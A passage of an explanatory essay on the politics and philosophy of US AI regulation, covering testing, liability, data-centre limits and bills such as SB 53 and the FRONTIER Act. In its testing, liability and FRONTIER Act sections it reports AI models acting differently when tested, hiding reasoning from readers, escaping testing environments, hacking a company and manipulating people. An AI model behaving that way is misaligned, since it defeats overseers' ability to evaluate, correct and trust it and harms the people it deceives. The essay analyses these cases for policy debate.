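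If legitimacy depends on the reasons, the bill fails, because a majority rejects each one. On what List calls the comprehensive deliberative account, a group should decide its reasons publicly and be able to defend them, just as people expect individuals to explain their actions. Otherwise a majority might act on a passing passion. But the result is harsh, because the bill would fail although two thirds of the public want it, and the habitat would lose its protection although every legislator supports protecting it.

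List offers another argument for voting on the conclusion: people are sometimes better judges of whether something is wrong than of what is wrong. He imagines the board of a space agency deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Each expert will probably notice a serious risk but probably won't identify the faulty part. A vote on whether the shuttle is safe is then reliable, while separate votes on each part would clear every part of a faulty shuttle.

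Voters may be in a similar position with AI. Suppose one of three possible dangers is real. Each voter has a 60% chance of recognising that models need checking, and those who do are equally likely to blame any of the three. A large electorate will vote for checks, even though about 80% of voters reject each danger as the reason. This argument assumes that voters are right more often than not and reach their views independently. Their views are not very independent if they have all read the same warnings from the same AI companies.

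### A regulator with money for one programme

Voting only on the conclusion works for the habitat because the rangers will do much the same work whatever the legislators' reasons were, but the design of a test depends on the reason for it. Suppose the bill becomes law without saying what the tests are for, and the agency can afford only one programme in its first two years. It could measure how well models do the work of accountants and paralegals, or whether they evade shutdown. Whichever it picks, it will be acting on a reason that two thirds of the public reject.

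If Congress had specified in the bill what to test for, the bill would have lost. Only the control bloc would vote for a bill to test only for loss of control, and only the jobs bloc would vote for one to test only for effects on jobs. So the vague bill passes, and the agency runs a programme that voters would have turned down.

List's minimal liberal account keeps reasons off what he calls the public agenda, the set of questions that a group decides together, because reasons usually make no practical difference once people have agreed on a policy. But the agency can't choose its tests without settling on a reason for the rule, so the rule's purpose is a practical question and belongs on the agenda even on his account.

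Congress could fund both programmes, which both blocs would support. If it can't afford that, it could pass a bill that puts one programme first and sets a date for the other. The jobs bloc might accept second place with a date, but it would have little reason to accept a promise without one. Congress could also tell the agency to start with whichever danger the evidence shows to be worst. That would favour the control bloc if the agency measures danger by deaths, and the jobs bloc if it measures danger by the number of people affected.

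At the November event that Mills describes, Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, argued against tackling AI one issue at a time. He said he understood starting with kids, but he wanted Congress to "go big" because time was going to move very quickly. His plan included product-liability rules and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before deployment. A big bill would only delay the choice between reasons for regulating AI, because the new agency would still have to decide whether to hire child psychologists or weapons experts first.

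### Testing

People who worry about everyday harms want tests for bias, fraud and danger to children. To check whether a hiring program is biased, an evaluator can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. To check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, she can pose as a troubled fifteen-year-old in a few thousand conversations. Many companies sell such products, and the faults often depend on how a company uses a model, so she has to test many systems and retest them after updates. When a product fails a test, the company can usually fix it. The government test that 79% favoured in the University of Maryland survey was mostly of this type.

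Someone who fears catastrophe wants tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, and for resistance to shutdown. Only a handful of companies build models that need these tests, but they are harder to run and a pass proves less. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's model Astra could tell it was being tested in about half of its safety tests. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agency that took on this work would be paying for research into how to test as well as for the tests.

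The two fears also call for tests at different times. Tests before release are early enough for the parent who fears for her son, since he can't talk to an unreleased chatbot, but they may be too late for the neighbour who fears a loss of control. OpenAI's agents have already hacked another company, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* takes as evidence that current systems can break out of safety confines. A system that can do that could cause harm before its developer finishes it, so the neighbour would want tests during development.

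Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to cover every reason for the review in one clause of the data-centre moratorium bill they introduced in spring 2026. The clause, quoted in the Dossier's hostile commentary *'Safe and Effective'*, would have the federal government review AI products before release to ensure that they don't threaten the well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity". The Dossier expects the review to become a tool of censorship, for which it has no evidence. But it points out that the bill names no agency and doesn't define its terms. This matters for any supporter of the bill, because whoever got the job could legally spend the whole budget on civil rights or all of it on preventing extinction.

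### Liability

Making companies pay for harm works best when there is an identifiable victim, a traceable cause and a bill that the company can afford. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) mentions seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that the developers' chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. If those families win, the companies can pay them. Insurance may help, since *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that existing policies already cover AI liability without naming it.

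In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making such cases easier to win. He explains that a plaintiff who sues for negligence must usually prove that the developer skipped some well-established precaution. He would instead apply strict liability, so that developers would have to pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already must. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that a broad version of strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have, and would hurt the people it was meant to protect if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety.

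Liability fails for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. An injurer without enough assets to compensate its victims is judgment-proof, and it tends to take too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a liability of about $20 billion. Suppose an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each death at only $1 million. The damages would be $1 trillion, fifty times that amount. Some AI companies have very high market values, but much of that value would disappear after such a disaster. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to prevent deaths beyond the number that would bankrupt it, and nobody could sue over human extinction.

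This is probably why Persily thought existing liability law inadequate for existential risk. Mills reports that Persily pointed to pre-deployment testing and incident reporting as additional safeguards. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible, so existing liability law may leave most of the problem unaddressed.

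Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to recruit people honestly, and manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, which a more capable system might do on a far larger scale. Weil would add punitive damages that reflect this larger risk.

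If there are *N* near misses for every catastrophe that does damage *H*, courts can make companies bear its full cost by charging *H*/*N* for each near miss. This works only if *H*/*N* is no more than *M*, the most that companies and their insurers can pay, so the largest catastrophe it can cover is *N* × *M*. Weil gives examples of 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and of ten. If *M* is $20 billion, 1,000 near misses would cover a catastrophe of $20 trillion, but ten would cover only $200 billion, a fifth of the damages in the example with a million deaths. Nobody knows the true ratio. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil says, governments may need to consider a backstop such as requiring approval before release, as for new drugs.

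Weil also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. Under the proposal, courts would therefore award these damages only when the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The parent and her neighbour would both like AI companies to pay, but their interests differ under this condition. If a chatbot harmed the parent's son through a fault unrelated to catastrophic risk, she would get only ordinary compensation.

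Other proposals for extreme risks run into the same limit on what anyone can pay. Weil would also require companies to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They estimate these could initially provide $350 million to $500 million, at most a fortieth of the $20 billion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wants strict liability for catastrophic harm. Tsalidis (2026) makes the institute's case in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, arguing that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer can absorb. But a company couldn't absorb it either, so the threat of having to pay would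 be a weak deterrent.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) defends putting liability first against three writers who see it mainly as a gap-filler until the government sets up proper regulation. Someone worried about chatbots and fraud can side with Weil fairly comfortably, but someone worried about catastrophe has to bet that many near misses will happen first. Some near misses may already be reaching the courts, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late November 2026 that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control.

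### Limits on data centres

A town that bans data centres avoids their noise and water use even if the company builds forty miles away. But *AISN #85*, which the Center for AI Safety published the week after the midterms, argues that people who voted for the ban because they feared advanced AI gain almost nothing from it. The center is one of the best-known organisations warning about AI catastrophe, so it had good reason to celebrate the votes. It says that companies will build in other states if some block construction, and in other countries if the ban is nationwide. AI can also keep improving without new sites, because better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same computing power. The center thinks AI systems could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before a shortage of data centres slows progress, so preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development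 process itself.

There is still little evidence that data-centre construction will move elsewhere. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) cites a Politico report that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could shift their focus to states with fewer restrictions. Gardner and Huddleston of Cato list Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia among the wider consequences of the backlash, but a company of that size would probably be building abroad anyway. Politico also said the election results could make data centres more expensive to build. Higher costs would slow development a little, and someone who fears losing control of AI might value even a short delay if safety researchers could use it.

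The jobs bloc would gain even less from these limits, because an accountant in Ohio can lose her job to a model running in Virginia. Campaigners still combine the causes. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites electricity prices, water and air pollution, and urges Democrats to support both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed only the moratorium, a legislator might tell voters that she had also acted on superintelligence, though the center's argument suggests she had done very little about it.

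### What would end a pause

A pause on more powerful models has to end at some point, and each ground implies a different point.

- For people who fear a loss of control, it ends when safety work has caught up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the advance of AI capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", as Homeland Security News Wire quotes him.
- For people who fear for workers, it ends when the gains are shared. Sanders said in December 2025 that a moratorium on data centres would give democracy a chance to catch up and ensure that AI's benefits go to everybody, according to Thubron (2025), in *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers*.
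- For people who fear higher electricity bills, it ends when the grid can supply the sites without raising household prices. New York simply chose a date. Its moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts lasts one year, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports.

A pause on new models might not do much for workers even while it lasted. Rodriguez points out that people could go on using today's AI products as they do now, and that existing models alone could transform the economy. That is reassuring for people who like using these products, but supporters worried about jobs would need limits on how employers use existing models.

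The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. That leaves open what counts as comprehensive. If Congress listed conditions for each reason for the ban, it could run into the discursive dilemma again.

List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three would vote against the sacrifice.

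Suppose a pause ends once workers are protected, developers can show that they control their models, and households no longer pay for data centres' power. Suppose also that Congress is split into three equal blocs, and each thinks that the condition it cares about most is unmet but the other two are met. If Congress votes on each condition separately, two thirds will vote yes each time and the pause will end. If it votes on whether all three are met, everyone will vote no. A pause bill therefore has to specify the conditions, who judges them and how.

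### An argument among safety advocates in 2023

Safety advocates were already arguing in September 2023 about whether campaigns based on present harms would win the wrong rules. They were responding to *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), an online forum post announcing a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. Meta was publishing the weights of its models, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone could download a copy and remove its safety measures. The protesters wanted Meta to stop, to take AI risks seriously and to accept responsibility for harms its AIs caused. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that protests are inherently adversarial and high-variance.

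One commenter thought Ngo's distinctions were essential for public advocacy. Polls already suggested that many voters could be persuaded to worry about AI killing everyone, so it was a good time to make that argument directly. Hiding it behind fears of moderate harm from today's models would gain campaigners nothing, the commenter argued, and governments might respond with policies that protected people from those harms but not from extinction.

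Another commenter, who was also encouraged by the polls, disagreed that this was hiding. The commenter argued that present harms and extinction are closely related problems, since both come down to getting AI systems to do what people want and nothing else, and that advocates should build coalitions because many movements have split into factions. If governments treated frontier models like nuclear power plants, which nobody can switch on without meeting a long list of safety criteria, a group worried about extinction could accept respect for intellectual property as one of the criteria. The list would reduce the danger directly and buy time. The commenter thought the public barely notices subtle differences in messages, but that those differences matter much more in drafting a law.

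The local votes against data centres left model development alone, roughly as the critic of coalitions feared. The defender could cite SB 53, a bill designed mainly against catastrophe that a service workers' union backed. The outcomes probably differed mainly because of the drafting. Residents wrote most of the local measures to control buildings near them, whereas Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 with catastrophic risk in mind.

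A coalition may also lose members once they get what they wanted. Understanding AI suggests that people who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may not stay engaged with wider questions about AI. Some opponents of the industry also dismiss extinction warnings as hype, and some safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. Allies who doubt each other's claims can still cooperate on a bill, but they are unlikely to defend each other's clauses when companies propose dropping one.

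### Where the grounds agree

Some measures can serve people who support them for different reasons, because they give the government a general ability without fixing its purpose in advance. An outside evaluator with access to a company's models can look for signs that a chatbot harms children or that a model evades shutdown. Much of the political fight is over granting that access, and people worried about either problem need to win it equally. After that, they compete only for the evaluator's time.

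Incident reporting is similar, since adding another kind of incident to a form takes little work. Its supporters also have quite different motives. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's, because insurers need the data. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants more use of AI, which many other supporters of reporting do not. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" for AI systems, though he is less sure of these than of rules against the theft of models.

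People who support a rule for different reasons can still disagree about its details. Aviation's incident reporting system keeps reports confidential so that pilots will admit mistakes. An engineer studying loss of control over AI would probably want the same protection for staff at AI companies, but a family suing over a chatbot would want the reports made public.

A power to order corrections is useful both against a chatbot that encourages self-harm and against a model that disables its own monitoring. It does little once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. This is true whether people use the model for fraud or for bioweapons, so supporters worried about either should want the power to apply before publication.

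A bill limited to access, reports and corrections might satisfy people who worry about children, fraud, weapons or loss of control. It would do much less for people who worry about jobs, because a layoff isn't a safety incident and a regulator couldn't order a company to correct a model for doing accounting well. They would need separate measures. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, suggested workforce training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs, though he admitted that such rules would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to tell when automation has caused a job loss.

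## Whether openly stated purposes and enacted laws supply the authority

A congresswoman who wants AI tests because she fears an engineered pandemic may welcome support from a union that wants the tests in order to protect jobs. If she has stated her purpose publicly, the union can ask for something in return, such as a date by which the tests will cover jobs, or withdraw its support. If she has kept quiet, the union has supported a purpose it had no chance to judge. Both cases can produce the same law with the same votes, so a poll can't show which one occurred.

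### The publicity condition

Philosophers use a test called the publicity condition, under which a policy is suspect if it would fail if people knew its purpose. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can work only when the principle behind it is hidden. One of his examples is a state that makes a promise to another state but reserves the right to break it when its own interests change. If the state announced this, nobody would rely on its promises.

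A ruler can apply Kant's test in private, but John Rawls wanted actual publicity. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the basic principles of their society on the understanding that everyone will know them, so they can't choose a principle that works only while most people believe something else. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to everyday politics in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They think officials should give their reasons in public, together with the information citizens need to assess them. They allow some secrets if officials can publicly defend keeping them. A police force, for example, could openly defend using unmarked cars while keeping their number plates secret.

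These versions lead to different judgments of a congressman who wants testing to prevent a loss of control of AI but argues for it only as a way to protect children. His policy would probably keep its support if he disclosed his reason, since most people in the AI Policy Institute's survey chose mandatory standards even though the question named that danger. He therefore passes Kant's test but fails Gutmann and Thompson's, because he hasn't given his real reason, and parents who might have demanded a clause on chatbots don't know that they need to.

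An openly stated second purpose differs from a hidden one because people can act on it. Opponents can attack it, supporters who reject it can bargain or leave, and regulators can read it in the statute when they set priorities. A law can therefore have several purposes, and its backers can disagree about which one matters, without deception.

Passing the test doesn't make a policy right. Kant pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his aims, and a majority in Congress could likewise announce a foolish law and enact it.

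### The laws in three states

The table lists the main American laws and bills on frontier AI, with the mildest first.

| Measure | Status | Strictest requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety plan and report critical incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
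| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | An independent safety audit every year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Introduced in the House | Government may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, December 2026 revisions | Announced | Government may order corrections or a pause when a developer hasn't reduced catastrophic risk enough |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in both chambers | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

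SB 53 states its purpose openly. Its findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers the same dangers. The law requires a safety plan from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and protects employees who report dangers. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. CalCompute has little to do with catastrophe, but anybody could see it in the bill. The state senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8.

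The text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act showed its purpose more clearly than its name, which might make a voter think of schools. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. That version defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that commits serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

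Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law is much closer to SB 53 and lacks the bar on risky releases, so the 58 to 1 vote was for a stricter law than New Yorkers got. Legislators also voted on the amendments, which kept the act's purpose. But negotiators removed the toughest clause in talks that hardly any voter could have followed.

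Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, which the other two states' laws do not. Trahan calls it the first such law in the nation.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

All three laws could have been void under a ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans put into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget bill, in 2025. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to go after states with their own AI protections, according to Trahan.

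The vote shows that almost no senator was willing to go on record supporting a ban on state AI laws once it was already failing. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it. The vote is much weaker evidence of support for the laws themselves. California and Illinois had not yet passed theirs, and Hochul had not signed New York's. A senator could have voted to let states regulate AI because she wanted to protect musicians from imitation, because she feared bioweapons, or because she thought such decisions belong to the states, even if she considered SB 53 foolish.

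The vote also does not show that senators would protect the state laws from every federal replacement. Trahan cites it as a narrow escape, though her own FRONTIER Act would displace some state rules. Her positions are consistent, because her bill would create federal duties in place of those rules, whereas the ban offered no replacement. But the 99 senators voted on the ban, and some of them may dislike her bill.

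### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of harm. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and does not count falls in the value of shares as damage.

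The duties grow with the size of the company:

- all frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours;
- large ones, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow it;
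- very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but must give written reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order. Most proposals for a general pause are less specific about how the pause would end.

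*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes statements from all six sponsors. Obernolte and Trahan both said the bill would protect people from catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The announcement states a second purpose just as openly, which is to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. Trahan and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for this.

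Because the sponsors announced that purpose, critics could oppose it at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill's federal duties count against the suspicion that safety was just an excuse for overriding the states. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, where SB 53 allows 15 days, and annual audits, as Illinois does. The bill does lack a whistleblower channel, although any member of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report a safety incident. The stronger objection is that states could no longer go further if the federal rules proved too weak.

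The package that the bill came from is harder to defend on this point. Saxena reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said it would apply to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and to parts of another on watermarks for AI content. Neither law has much to do with catastrophe, so a voter who heard only that the package dealt with extreme risks would not have guessed that it affected them.

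Trahan's December revisions would make the bill much stricter. Developers would have to admit evaluators and report near misses as well as critical incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model whenever a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, rather than only when the danger was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the bill's system of independent verifiers, had asked for powers to intervene earlier on the day the bill appeared. Trahan says she is also responding to the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

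She published these changes before putting them to a vote, as the publicity condition requires. But she announced them under her own name, so it isn't clear that the three Republican sponsors accept them. In July she had said the bill would protect people without slowing innovation, but a power to pause models could slow it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar state their purpose in the title of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When they introduced it, Sanders called AI an existential threat to humanity and attacked the handful of technology executives who write their own rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Leicht may be right that this continues an older fight against corporate power, but Sanders states both aims in the same sentence.

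The bill would pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so the bill would cover more models and probably more companies. Companies that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, in addition to the prison terms for individuals.

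The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in September. The summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which existing models arguably already do. The introduced version covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The new definition is better, but people who answered the earlier Data for Progress poll couldn't have known which systems the bill would ban.

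The purpose is also clearer than the way the pause would end. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by appointing a secretary to write minimal rules quickly, while one who liked it could prolong it for years by leaving the department half-staffed. Under Gutmann and Thompson's standard, the sponsors would have to explain what the rules must contain, since the length of the pause depends on them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says only that the rules should ensure safe and secure development.

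### Whether a statute needs a poll behind it

An elected legislature passed SB 53 by recorded votes, and the danger it is meant to prevent is stated in its text. Its defenders can argue that it would have the same authority even if nobody had ever polled the public on AI. Dahl's view of what elections confer and the trustee model of representation both support this argument. In a poll, a thousand people respond to a sentence and nobody is accountable for the result, whereas legislators vote on a full text after opponents have had a chance to object, and the next legislature can repeal it.

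One objection is that few voters know what the law says. If almost nobody has heard of SB 53, Californians can't reward or punish anyone for it, and its purpose is public only in the sense that people could look it up.

If a law had authority only when the public could describe its contents, most statutes would lack it, since few people could describe a banking law. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks only that the full justification for a society's principles be available to citizens who want it, without supposing that all of them will study it. In practice, companies, campaigners and reporters read bills on the public's behalf, and they have good reasons to look for alarming clauses and publicise them. They don't always do so honestly, as the California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 showed.

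That protection is weaker when the companies and the safety advocates want the same bill. In June 2026 a frontier AI developer published a blueprint for Congress to copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. The blueprint came out in the same week as the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If most of the organisations that follow AI bills are content, the public may hear little about what the states would give up. Congress could still pass the bill legitimately, but voters would know less about it than if the companies had fought it.

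Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, and its medical uses would save 500 lives. The expected loss is 100 lives, so a verifier who simply compared the two numbers would pass the model.

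Some balancing is unavoidable, because no useful model is perfectly safe. King, who works on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute so that they can change. But none of the six sponsors mentioned the balancing test in their joint announcement. Large majorities in both parties told Fox News that protecting the public should come ahead of innovation, and some of them might not recognise the test as what they wanted. Congress would still have the authority to adopt it, but a sponsor would have a much weaker case for saying that voters had asked for it.

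Voters would also have limited means of checking how verifiers applied the standard. Companies would have to publish each verifier's report within 30 days, but they could remove trade secrets and security details, and the full reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Most of this secrecy can meet Gutmann and Thompson's condition, because the bill requires companies to justify what they remove and lets officials challenge a report if a company has removed too much. The secrecy in the government's annual summary of safety incidents, due from January 2028, is harder to defend. The summary would combine and anonymise the incidents, so a voter that November might know how many there had been but not which company was responsible.

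Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. If Trahan reintroduces hers with the balancing test, she could explain the test at that point. If her bill lost much of its support as a result, she would know that the support had depended on people not having heard of the test.
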